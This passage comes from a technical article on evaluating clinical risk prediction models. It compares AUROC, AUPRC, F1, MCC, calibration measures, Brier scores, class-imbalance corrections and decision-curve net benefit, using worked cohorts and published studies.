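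The limit alone does not justify that advice. In a test set of fixed size, a group whose event rate approaches zero will eventually have no events, and so no misranked pairs within the group. Its patients are also ranked at the bottom of the list, so they no longer outrank events in the other group. All remaining mistakes are then within the other group, whether a developer optimizes AUPRC or AUROC. The theorem does not show how the two measures differ at ordinary event rates such as 1% and 5%.

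McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that perfect calibration is a restrictive assumption. Their theorem also concerns event rates, not group size. In the worked cohort, group B is small and has the higher event rate and the lower sensitivity. It makes up 10% of the cohort and 10.5% of flagged patients, so giving flagged patients extra weight would hardly favour either group.

### The experiments

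To measure the effect at ordinary rates, McDermott and colleagues created two equal-sized groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, and started from a ranking with an AUROC of about 0.85. In one experiment, they corrected one mistake at each of 50 steps. They picked mistakes at random to raise the AUROC, and always picked the highest-scoring one to raise the AUPRC. In another, they randomly shuffled nearby patients in the ranking, kept the best of a small number of shuffles, and repeated this 25 times.

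Choosing by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups about equally, whereas choosing by AUPRC mainly improved it in the 5% group. With AUPRC, the 1% group's AUROC fell in the shuffling experiment.

The first experiment assumes the second theorem, because it always corrects the highest-scoring mistake without calculating the AUPRC. The shuffling experiment is a better test, but each group had only 100 patients, so the group with a 1% event rate had only one event. Repeating the experiment on 20 random datasets averages out some of the noise, but does not show what would happen with thousands of patients and a model that cannot move each patient independently.

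The other experiments used four real datasets. Only MIMIC, which contains intensive care records, is clinical.

| Dataset | Outcome | Event rates by sex | Event rates by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 30.1% and 10.7% | 24.6% and 12.2% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | 52.0% and 39.4% | 55.4% and 42.3% |
| LSAC | Passing the bar exam | 96.0% and 95.0% | 96.5% and 77.2% |
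| MIMIC | Death in intensive care | 12.5% and 11.9% | 13.9% and 9.3% |

McDermott and colleagues made the groups equal in size and trained many decision-tree models on each dataset, giving the group with the higher event rate between 1 and 50 times the weight of the other. They checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to rank that group better than the other, and whether this tendency was stronger than for models with a high overall AUROC.

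The results were mixed when the groups had similar event rates. When the rates differed more, a high AUPRC was more strongly associated with an advantage for the higher-rate group. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the ratio of event rates and the strength of this association was 0.905 (*p* = 0.002).

This pattern fits the theory, but the evidence for clinical models is limited. The eight comparisons come from four datasets, and the two largest ratios between event rates come from the income data. In MIMIC, the higher event rate is at most 1.5 times the lower one. None of the outcomes is as rare as death after planned surgery, and most law graduates in the data passed the bar exam. McDermott and colleagues call the effect mild and suggest that larger differences in event rates would strengthen it.

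Medical opinion is divided. Van Calster and colleagues cite the article in support of the AUROC, while *ESR Essentials* still recommends the AUPRC when events are rare.

### When a top-weighted measure is justified

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than missed cases and fairness between groups is not a concern. Their example is choosing candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They prefer AUROC for comparing models without a particular use in mind, for screening where a missed cancer is the main harm, and for sharing scarce resources among different groups. They do not object to reporting both.

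In early cancer screening, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the risk ranking can be the wrong choice even though the outcome is rare. A clinic that wants to miss few cancers sets a low threshold, so everyone near the top gets a follow-up test, and swapping two of them doesn't change who is tested. The ranking corrections that matter are further down, close to the threshold.

A shortage of treatment places is a better reason, but it does not always favour average precision. If a clinic could treat only one of the ten patients in the list, only the upper swap would give treatment to someone who would otherwise die. If it could treat five, only the lower swap would matter, because it moves the second death from rank six to rank five. Average precision still rises 7.5 times as much for the upper swap.

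A clinic that knows its capacity can instead calculate the PPV and sensitivity for that number of patients, as Alkayali and colleagues did for readmission programmes. Average precision makes most sense when places are scarce, nobody yet knows how many there will be, and the groups have similar event rates.

Giving equal weight to every correction in a model's ranking is not neutral either. McDermott and colleagues argue that, without a specific use in mind, there is no reason to value one correction over another. But Hand's objection still applies to a hospital that acts at a 5% risk, because only corrections that move patients across that threshold affect its decisions.

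Van Calster and colleagues advise against AUPRC for models that support medical decisions. It passes their first test because, like the AUROC, it is semi-proper. It fails the second because leaving out true negatives makes an implicit assumption about the consequences of errors, rather than weighing them according to the decision. They make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in a scan, where true negatives are not well defined.

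### Why F1 fails both tests

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity, which is low if either of them is low. In terms of the confusion matrix,

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives).

For the worked cohort, the model's F1 is 336 / (336 + 978 + 52) = 0.25. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes F1 as well suited to rare positives because it leaves out the true negatives. A rule that flags nobody has an F1 of zero, though its accuracy in the worked cohort is 97.8%. Adding the 10,000 healthy patients from the earlier example would not change the model's F1, since the model flags none of them.

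In medicine, though, the true negatives are people who avoid an unnecessary intervention. Removing all 8,802 of them from the worked cohort leaves the F1 at 0.25, even though the model would then flag every remaining survivor and still miss 52 of the 220 deaths. That is worse than flagging everyone without a model, which would catch all the deaths with no additional false alarms.

F1 also depends on which outcome researchers call the event. If they keep the same flags but count survival instead of death as the event, the 8,802 true negatives become true positives and F1 rises from 0.25 to 0.94.

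These properties explain why F1 fails the test of focus. It also fails the test of properness. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the number of patients flagged plus the number of events. Flagging one more patient with a true risk of *t* adds an expected 2*t* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so F1 is expected to rise only if *t* is more than half the current F1.

In the worked cohort, half the F1 of 0.25 is about 12%. Flagging patients with a true risk between 5% and 12% therefore lowers the F1, even though the hospital has decided to act at a risk of 5%. A model that wrongly gave these patients risks below 5% would have a higher F1 than one with the correct probabilities.

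Similarly, the correction by Van Calster and colleagues that lowered ADNEX's accuracy also lowered its F1 at the 10% threshold from 0.82 to 0.76, but left its AUPRC unchanged.

F1 can also favor a different model from AUROC and AUPRC. Chen and colleagues compared a version of their neural network that used no text with the American Society of Anesthesiologists' physical status class, a doctor's rating of the patient's general health. The network ranked patients better, with an AUROC of 0.959 against 0.892 and an AUPRC of 0.319 against 0.149. But at a cut-off of 0.5, its F1 was 0.212, compared with 0.266 for the doctor's rating.

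The cut-off probably explains most of this. Chen and colleagues weighted each death about 78 times as heavily as a survivor when training the network, which raises its predicted risks. At a cut-off of 0.5, the network caught 88.5% of the deaths with a PPV of 12%, while the rating caught 40.9% with a PPV of 20%. A hospital trying to avoid missed deaths might well prefer the network, despite its lower F1.

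### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the flags and the outcomes, both coded as 0 or 1. With TP, TN, FP and FN for the four cells of the confusion matrix,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

It is 1 for perfect flags and about 0 for random ones. In the worked cohort it is 0.31, and it stays the same if researchers predict survival instead of death, because it uses all four cells symmetrically. Some researchers therefore regard it as the most comprehensive measure of classification.

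The MCC still depends on the event rate. With the same sensitivity and false-positive rate, it would be 0.63 if 20% of patients died. According to the anomaly detection article, it can also become unstable when events are extremely rare.

Van Calster and colleagues class the MCC as purely statistical, so it meets the focus criterion, but it is improper at the thresholds clinicians use. Their correction of ADNEX lowered the model's MCC at the 10% threshold from 0.63 to 0.48, a larger drop than for F1.

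## Calibration: whether a predicted 2% means 2%

The correction that lowered ADNEX's accuracy, F1 and MCC made its probabilities more accurate. Those three measures could not show the improvement because they use each patient's flag, not the predicted probability. Calibration has its own measures, which Van Calster and colleagues sort into four increasingly strict levels: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

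### Mean and weak calibration

A model has mean calibration if its average predicted risk equals the event rate. The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio, which is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. In the ADNEX test, 434 of the 894 women had cancer, while the predicted probabilities added up to about 353, so the O:E ratio was 1.23.

The calibration intercept measures the same kind of error in log-odds, where the log-odds of a risk *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). It is the constant *a* that best fits the test patients in

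log-odds of the event = *a* + log-odds of the predicted risk.

An intercept of zero is ideal, and a negative one means the predictions are too high. ADNEX's intercept was 0.81, so its predicted odds had to be multiplied by e^0.81, or about 2.25. This correction raises a predicted 10% to 20%.

Mean calibration can hide errors that cancel out, such as risks that are too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. Weak calibration also requires the right amount of spread. To check it, researchers fit

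log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk,

where *b* is the calibration slope. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, which is typical of an overfitted model, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.05, so its spread was about right.

Neither the O:E ratio nor the calibration slope can replace the other. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) used data from 38,642 patients, 7.0% of whom died, to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. The O:E ratio was 1.01, but the slope was 0.72. Their other example, a model that predicts the return of breast cancer, had a slope of 1.10 but an O:E ratio of 1.27.

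### Moderate and strong calibration

An intercept and a slope describe a straight line, but the real relationship between predicted risk and observed event rate may be curved. Moderate calibration requires that, among patients with any given predicted risk, the proportion who have the event equals that risk. Researchers check this with a calibration plot, which shows the observed event rate against the predicted risk. A smoothed curve through the data should follow the diagonal.

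Many calibration plots show only ten points, one for each tenth of the patients ranked by predicted risk. For the heart attack model, nine points were at predicted risks below 20%, and the tenth was at about 40%. The smoothed curve showed that predictions above 20% were too high, and that the error was largest beyond the last point. Riley and colleagues note that the model could still be useful because its calibration was very good between 5% and 10%, where doctors are more likely to set a threshold.

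Even a moderately calibrated model can give the wrong risk for identifiable groups of patients. In the worked cohort, 2.2% of patients die, so a model that predicts 2.2% for everyone is moderately calibrated, although the true rates are 2.0% in group A and 4.0% in group B. Strong calibration requires predicted risks to match event rates for every combination of predictor values. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice, but researchers can draw separate calibration plots for the groups that matter to them.

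The integrated calibration index (ICI) reduces the plot to one number, the average distance between the predicted risks and the smoothed curve. For ADNEX it was 0.094, or about nine percentage points. The ICI does not show whether predictions were too high or too low, or at which risks the errors occurred. Riley and colleagues and Van Calster and colleagues both advise against the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, because its *p*-value depends on the grouping and the sample size and does not measure the size of the error.

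### What a rare outcome does to the plot

If the predicted risks in the worked cohort are correct and follow the bell curves used earlier, about 8,100 of the 10,000 patients have a risk below 2%, only about 230 have a risk above 20%, and about 60 have a risk above 50%. On a plot running from 0 to 100%, those 60 patients take up half the width, and their observed death rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The thresholds of 5% and 10% are squeezed into the bottom left-hand corner. Riley and colleagues recommend adding a confidence band to the curve and a histogram of the predicted risks below it. The histogram at least shows where there are few patients.

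Measures that use bins can miss miscalibration completely. The expected calibration error (ECE), popular in machine learning, sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the event rate in each bin. Suppose a model gives half of the cohort a risk of 0.4% and the other half 4.0%, but 110 patients (2.2%) die in each half. The predictions are worthless, but with ten bins of equal width, everyone is in the bin from 0 to 10%, where the mean prediction and the death rate are both 2.2%, so the ECE is zero. With two bins containing equal numbers of patients, the ECE is 1.8 percentage points.

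A model that gives every patient the event rate has an expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero, so a low ECE does not show that a model can distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients. Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless class the ECE as strictly proper.

### The Brier score

The Brier score, a strictly proper measure of overall performance, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If everyone's predicted risk equals the event rate *p*, the score is

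*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*).

A model that assigns every patient the overall event rate has a Brier score of 0.25 at an event rate of 50%, 0.0215 in the worked cohort and 0.0099 at an event rate of 1%. When the outcome is rare, a model can therefore have a Brier score that looks excellent without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

The scaled Brier score removes this advantage:

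scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

The scaled Brier score is 0 for a model that gives every patient the overall event rate and 1 for a perfect model. On the unscaled score, where lower is better, the heart attack model scored 0.059 and ADNEX scored 0.133. Predicting the event rate for everyone would have scored 0.065 for the heart attack patients and 0.25 for the women with tumours. The scaled scores are therefore about 0.10 for the heart attack model and 0.47 for ADNEX.

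Scaling does not make scores for different outcomes fully comparable. In the worked cohort, a model with correct probabilities and an AUROC of 0.92 would have a scaled score of only about 0.23, because most patients who die had a low predicted risk. The score is most useful for comparing models on the same patients.

### ADNEX before and after recalibration

For their correction, Van Calster and colleagues fitted the equation for weak calibration and replaced each of ADNEX's probabilities with the fitted one.

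| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| O:E ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ICI | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Scaled Brier score | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 at a 10% threshold | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The O:E ratio and slope are perfect by construction, since the same women supplied the correction and the test.

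The confusion matrix shows why accuracy and F1 fell. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX missed 20 cancers and raised 164 false alarms before the correction, and missed seven and raised 269 afterwards. That is about eight extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, and using a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine. Accuracy still fell because there were 92 fewer correct classifications overall.

### Training on a false event rate

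ADNEX's predictions were too low because it was used in a new population. Many developers cause the opposite error, predictions that are too high, by balancing the two classes before they train a model for a rare outcome. Random undersampling discards patients without the event until the classes are equal, and random oversampling copies patients who had it. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial patients with the event by interpolating between real ones.

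In the worked cohort, undersampling would keep only 220 of the 9,780 survivors. Among patients with any given characteristics, the ratio of deaths to survivors would rise by a factor of

9,780 / 220 = 44.5.

A model that learns these data accurately will therefore multiply every patient's odds of death by 44.5.

| True risk | Predicted risk after balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.12% | 5% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 2.2% | 50% |
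| 5% | 70% |
| 20% | 92% |

Both columns rank patients in the same order, so the AUROC need not change. But a hospital that used a predicted risk of 5% as its threshold would now flag everyone with a true risk above 0.12%, roughly seven in ten patients.

To undo the damage, divide the predicted odds by the same factor. If *q* is the prediction from the balanced model and *k* is the ratio of non-events to events in the original data, the corrected risk is

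*q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*)).

With *k* = 44.5, a prediction of 50% becomes 2.2% again. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues (2024) propose a correction of this kind in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*. In their simulations and in data from a large stroke trial, the balanced models were generally much better calibrated with the correction than without it, and their AUROC was the same.

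Weighting has the same effect without changing the data. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a systematic review, describes a model whose developers gave each patient who died by suicide 124 times the weight of each patient who did not. Such weights raise a predicted risk of 0.8% to 50%.

### Simulations and real patients

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested balancing with ordinary and ridge logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and event rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. They ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new patients.

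Balancing never raised the median AUROC, and undersampling often lowered it. The calibration intercepts shifted by about the logarithm of the class ratio, as expected mathematically.

| Event rate | Intercept predicted by the arithmetic | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Refitting the intercept on the original training data corrected nearly all of the balanced models. However, SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling also made predictions too extreme, which a new intercept cannot fix.

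Balancing raised sensitivity at a 50% threshold. At that threshold and a 1% event rate, models trained without balancing had a median sensitivity of zero. Lowering the threshold achieved a similar trade-off between sensitivity and specificity without distorting the predicted probabilities.

Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to more flexible methods. They combined six algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, with each of four ways of balancing the data and with no balancing. They trained all 30 combinations on 2,000 simulated datasets in each of 18 scenarios, which had event rates of 50%, 20% or 2%.

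At an event rate of 20%, every form of balancing made predicted risks too high, except random oversampling with a random forest. At 2%, only models with no correction for imbalance had calibration intercepts centred on zero, although their calibration curves varied widely between datasets. Balancing raised the Brier score of logistic regression from 0.02 to between 0.15 and 0.19, whereas predicting zero risk for everyone would have scored 0.02.

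Carriero and colleagues then refitted each model's intercept on the validation data, the most favourable setting for recalibration. The calibration intercepts became zero, but the slopes did not change, and balanced models were still seldom better calibrated than unbalanced ones. In a case study of deaths within 90 days of admission to intensive care, all the balanced models overestimated risk, including the random forest with oversampling.

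Van Calster and van Smeden co-authored all three of these studies, so confirmation by another group is valuable. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total. Balancing changed the AUROC by 0.01 or less on average and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080.

One of their models predicted death within 48 hours in intensive care, where the event rate was 4.6%. Undersampling lowered its AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.88 but raised its Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155, which is worse than the 0.044 obtained by predicting 4.6% for every patient. The calibration intercept fell from −0.05 to −3.16, close to the −3.03 expected from the arithmetic.

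Developers of balancing methods have rarely checked for this harm. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews 71 empirical studies, none of which reported a calibration measure.

### The case for resampling

Ordinary logistic regression maximizes the likelihood of the data, and *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2016) shows that its average predicted risk equals the observed event rate in the data used to fit it. Defenders often assume instead that standard methods neglect rare events. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Low Birth Weight Prediction* (2026), for example, wrongly states that logistic regression minimizes overall classification error and therefore under-predicts rare events.

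A better argument for balancing is that it helps some algorithms rank patients. In simulations by Carriero and colleagues, support vector machines gained from every form of balancing when events were rare, and random forests gained a little. Andersen and colleagues found such a gain in one of their ten datasets, where undersampling raised the AUROC of a random forest for low blood sugar in intensive care from 0.88 to 0.91, although its AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19. A developer who improves discrimination this way could recalibrate the model afterwards.

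Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, makes this case with random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. On average, SMOTE raised the AUROC from 0.850 to 0.867 and the ECE only from 0.052 to 0.061. Recalibration then cut the ECE to 0.021 but lowered the AUROC to 0.848, slightly below the value without SMOTE, partly because Liu had to set aside 30% of the training data for recalibration.

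Four of the five datasets also had event rates between 24% and 35%, so the average is weak evidence about rare outcomes. In the fifth, which had an event rate of 1.4% and only 34 events, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the tiny training sets of about 50 observations, because models trained on another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But that sample had the same artificial event rate, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of sample size from the effect of changing the event rate.

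Liu also found that the simple odds correction does not work for SMOTE. The synthetic patients change both the number of patients with the event and the spread of their characteristics, so the developer has to recalibrate on real data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues sensibly argue that balancing followed by recalibration is worthwhile only if it improves discrimination.

### Calibration without fitting a model

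A model may not give calibrated risks even if its developer does not change the event rate. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) tested a new kind of model in a preregistered simulation. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network already trained on millions of simulated tables. It takes a hospital's data as a prompt and returns risks for new patients without further fitting.

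Because the simulation set each patient's true risk, Ebrahim could measure the errors in the probabilities directly. The core of the study combined event rates of 3%, 10% and 30% with four types of relationship between predictors and risk, and with development samples of 200 to 3,000 patients. It compared three foundation models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with established methods. The main comparator was FLIC, a logistic regression that Puhr and colleagues designed for data with few events. FLIC uses a penalty to stabilize the coefficients, then resets the intercept so that the average prediction matches the event rate.

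The table gives the share of samples of 3,000 patients that achieved weak calibration, for which Ebrahim required an intercept within 0.1 of zero, a slope within 0.1 of 1, and an average risk within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at the 3% event rate).

| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

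At an event rate of 3%, a sample of 3,000 patients, with about 90 events, gave at best an even chance of weak calibration. In the core scenarios, the foundation models were clearly better than FLIC only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events, where FLIC's predictions were far too extreme. They did better across 1,000 randomly drawn designs, where their calibration error was clearly smaller than FLIC's in 25% to 38% of designs and clearly larger in none.

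TabICLv2 did worst because its predictions were too low. With 3,000 patients and a true event rate of 3%, its average predicted risk was about 2.4%. One cause is its temperature setting, which its developers fixed at 0.9. The model divides every log-odds by this number, which pushes probabilities away from 50%. When an event is rare, nearly all predicted risks are below 50%, so they move down, and a risk of 3% becomes 2.1%. Changing the temperature to 1.0 removed up to about half of the model's calibration error in the scenarios with 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate.

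In four real clinical datasets, no model stayed well calibrated when the event rate differed between populations, but recalibrating on 500 local patients largely corrected the predictions. Recalibrating on too few patients can make predictions worse. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, recalibrating TabPFN-3.5 on 100 patients, about ten of whom had the event, raised its average error from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on even 500 local patients made predictions slightly worse when the original model was built on data from 3,000 patients in the same population.

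## Net benefit: whether acting on the predictions helps

Net benefit puts the harm from missed cases and the harm from unnecessary interventions on one scale. Discrimination and calibration don't account for these harms, so good results on both do not show that a hospital should use a model. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed net benefit for prediction models because it requires only the test data and a decision threshold. They first applied it to models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles.

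### From four outcomes to one number

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, derive the formula from the four cells of the confusion matrix. Let a true positive have the value *a*, a false positive *b*, a false negative *c* and a true negative *d*. For a patient whose risk is *p*, the expected value of acting is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and the expected value of not acting is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Acting is therefore better if

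*p*(*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*)(*d* − *b*).

Here *a* − *c* is the benefit of acting on a patient who has the event, and *d* − *b* is the harm of acting on one who does not. The two sides are equal when *p* is at the threshold *t*, so

*t*/(1 − *t*) = (*d* − *b*)/(*a* − *c*).

The odds of the threshold equal the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a true positive. At a 5% threshold, this ratio is 1/19.

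Now compare using the model with treating nobody. Each true positive would otherwise have been a false negative, so it adds *a* − *c*. Each false positive would otherwise have been a true negative, so it subtracts *d* − *b*. Dividing everything by *a* − *c* makes one true positive the unit, which gives

net benefit = true positives/*N* − (false positives/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where *N* is the number of patients. The formula seems to leave out false negatives and true negatives, but as Van Calster and colleagues point out, they are already in it, because the benefit and the harm are both differences from those cells. Peirce's 1884 formula for the average profit per tornado forecast has the same form.

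In the worked cohort, "treating" a patient could mean having a consultant surgeon and a consultant anaesthetist in the operating theatre. The table compares three strategies at the 5% threshold.

| Strategy | True positives | False positives | Net benefit per patient | Net benefit per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the model | 168 | 978 | 0.0117 | 117 |
| Treat everyone | 220 | 9,780 | −0.0295 | −295 |
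| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The harm from the model's 978 false alarms equals the benefit of 51 true positives. Subtracting those 51 from the model's true positives leaves 117, so using the model is worth as much as flagging 117 patients who would die and raising no false alarms. Treating everyone would include every patient who would die, but at this threshold it is worse than treating no one.

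*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model has a higher net benefit than treating nobody if its PPV is above the threshold, and a higher net benefit than treating everyone if the event rate among unflagged patients is below the threshold. In the worked cohort, the PPV is 14.7% and the event rate among unflagged patients is 0.6%, so the model meets both conditions at the 5% threshold.

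The same check works on published results. At a threshold of 10%, the best model in *Predictive machine learning model for 30-day hospital readmissions* beat both defaults, despite a specificity of only 44%. The readmission rate was above the threshold among flagged patients (16%) and below it among unflagged patients (6%).

### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each model and one for each default. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, explain it with an invented blood marker for prostate cancer. Of 100 men being considered for biopsy, 25 have high-grade cancer. The marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. Biopsying only the men who test positive would spare 25 men an unnecessary biopsy and miss three cancers.

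| Threshold | Biopsies accepted per cancer found | Net benefit, biopsy everyone | Net benefit, biopsy if marker positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.211 | 0.194 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.167 | 0.164 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.063 | 0.095 |

The lines cross at a threshold of about 11%. Avoiding 25 biopsies justifies missing three cancers only above that threshold. Readers could not work this out from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

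For both strategies, net benefit falls as the threshold rises, because each false alarm counts for more. The useful comparison is therefore between strategies at the same threshold, and the marker's higher net benefit at 5% than at 20% does not mean that it works better at 5%.

### Choosing the range of thresholds

The range of thresholds should come from clinical reasoning, before anyone looks at the results. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. Other urologists might biopsy at a risk of 6% or 7%. The urologist rules out anything below 5%, because about 5% of all 70-year-olds have such a cancer and about 4% of biopsies cause an infection. A patient who dislikes medical procedures might accept a biopsy only at a risk of 15%, but hardly anyone would refuse one at 20%. The decision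 curve therefore needs to run only from 5% to 20%.

Many researchers instead choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, the score Peirce proposed for Finley's tornadoes. Multiplying it by the event rate *π* gives

true positives/*N* − (false positives/*N*) × *π*/(1 − *π*),

which is net benefit with the event rate in place of the threshold. Maximizing the Youden index thus means accepting 44 false alarms per death in the worked cohort, and 199 if the event rate were 0.5%. A hospital's view of how much trouble a false alarm causes should not change because deaths become rarer. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, accordingly treat the Youden index as a measure of accuracy and net benefit as a measure of utility.

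A default threshold of 50% errs in the other direction, because it treats a false alarm and a missed event as equally bad. *Limited Predictability of Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage from Routine Pre-CT Clinical Variables* concerns bleeding inside the skull in older people after minor falls. At 50%, the models that the researchers trained without class balancing flagged none of the patients with a bleed, despite AUROCs of up to 0.679, so their net benefit could not be above zero.

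The cost of the default can be calculated for the Brazilian model that predicts kidney replacement therapy, since *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula in terms of published rates:

net benefit = sensitivity × *π* − false-positive rate × (1 − *π*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Suppose a hospital accepts nine false alarms for each patient who needs dialysis. If it flags patients at a 10% risk, the net benefit is about 66 true positives per 1,000 admissions. With the same model and the same trade-off, the net benefit drops to about 32 if the hospital flags patients only at a 50% risk.

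### When the better ranking does more harm

Net benefit uses the threshold both to select patients and to weight the errors. This makes sense only if about 5% of patients with a predicted risk of 5% have the outcome, so miscalibration can cancel out the benefit of good discrimination. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* describes a choice between a miscalibrated prostate cancer model with an AUROC of 0.67 and another model with an AUROC of 0.61. Neither the higher AUROC nor the miscalibration settles which model a clinic should use.

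The worked cohort shows how large the effect can be. A hypothetical competing model has an AUROC of 0.95, but its developers balanced the classes before training and did not correct the probabilities. The calculation uses the same kind of bell curves as before.

| Model | AUROC | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 168 | 978 | 0.0117 |
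| Competitor, uncorrected | 0.95 | 218 | 5,290 | −0.0060 |
| Competitor, corrected | 0.95 | 173 | 618 | 0.0141 |

The uncorrected competitor ranks patients better than the original model and flags nearly every patient who dies, but the hospitals would get more net benefit from treating nobody than from using it. Dividing its predicted odds by 44.5 gives it the highest net benefit of the three without changing how it ranks patients.

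As Hoessly explains, when predicted risks are too high, the model flags low-risk patients, which can push the PPV below the threshold. This is most likely when the threshold is above the event rate, as it is here. When predicted risks are too low, the model misses high-risk patients and can do worse than treating everyone, mostly at thresholds below the event rate.

ADNEX underestimated the risk of cancer, and its 10% threshold was far below the 49% of women who had cancer. Its net benefit was still 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the more extensive operation. Recalibration raised it to 0.444, because the benefit of finding more cancers slightly outweighed the harm of more false alarms. The gain is tiny, but it correctly reflects an improvement, whereas accuracy fell.

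*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) shows that, over a fixed set of thresholds, a higher AUROC raises the largest possible area under the net benefit curve but not the smallest. A model that ranks patients well may therefore still have little net benefit.

### Net benefit in surgical studies

In the English shoulder replacement study by Valsamis and colleagues, AUROC and net benefit ranked the models differently. The models had an AUROC of 0.76 for death within 90 days and 0.64 for revision surgery. But the models for death had a net benefit only up to a threshold of about 3%, with slightly negative values at some higher thresholds, while the models for revision within five years had a net benefit at every threshold examined.

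The event rates probably explain much of this. Only 0.3% of patients died within 90 days, so a patient with a 3% risk has about ten times the average risk, and very few patients are above that. The result means that a surgeon who would change the plan only at a 5% risk of death gains nothing from the higher AUROC. It does not show that the revision models are better, because the two outcomes call for different decisions.

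An event can also be too common for a model to help. In *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM*, Bogovic, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested a long-established surgical risk score on 194 patients who had part of the liver removed in Regensburg. For complications of at least moderate severity, which 75% of patients had, the AUROC was 0.696. But at every threshold from 5% to 50%, using the score had no greater net benefit than treating everyone as high-risk. It could have had more only by identifying a group of patients whose complication rate was below the threshold, and there were few such patients. Bogovic and colleagues nevertheless consider the scores useful after local recalibration.

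Most studies do not make this comparison. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery, notes that decision curves are still uncommon in that field. In a large national comparison, machine learning had only a modest advantage in net benefit over the established risk score.

### Patients with different preferences

Net benefit depends on a value judgement about what level of risk justifies acting, and patients differ in how they feel about a biopsy or a bigger operation. Vickers and colleagues reply that researchers do not need each patient's threshold, only a range that covers the reasonable ones. If one strategy has the highest net benefit over the whole range, differences between patients do not affect which strategy to choose. If doctors have no idea what level of risk would justify acting, a predicted probability is of no clinical use to them.

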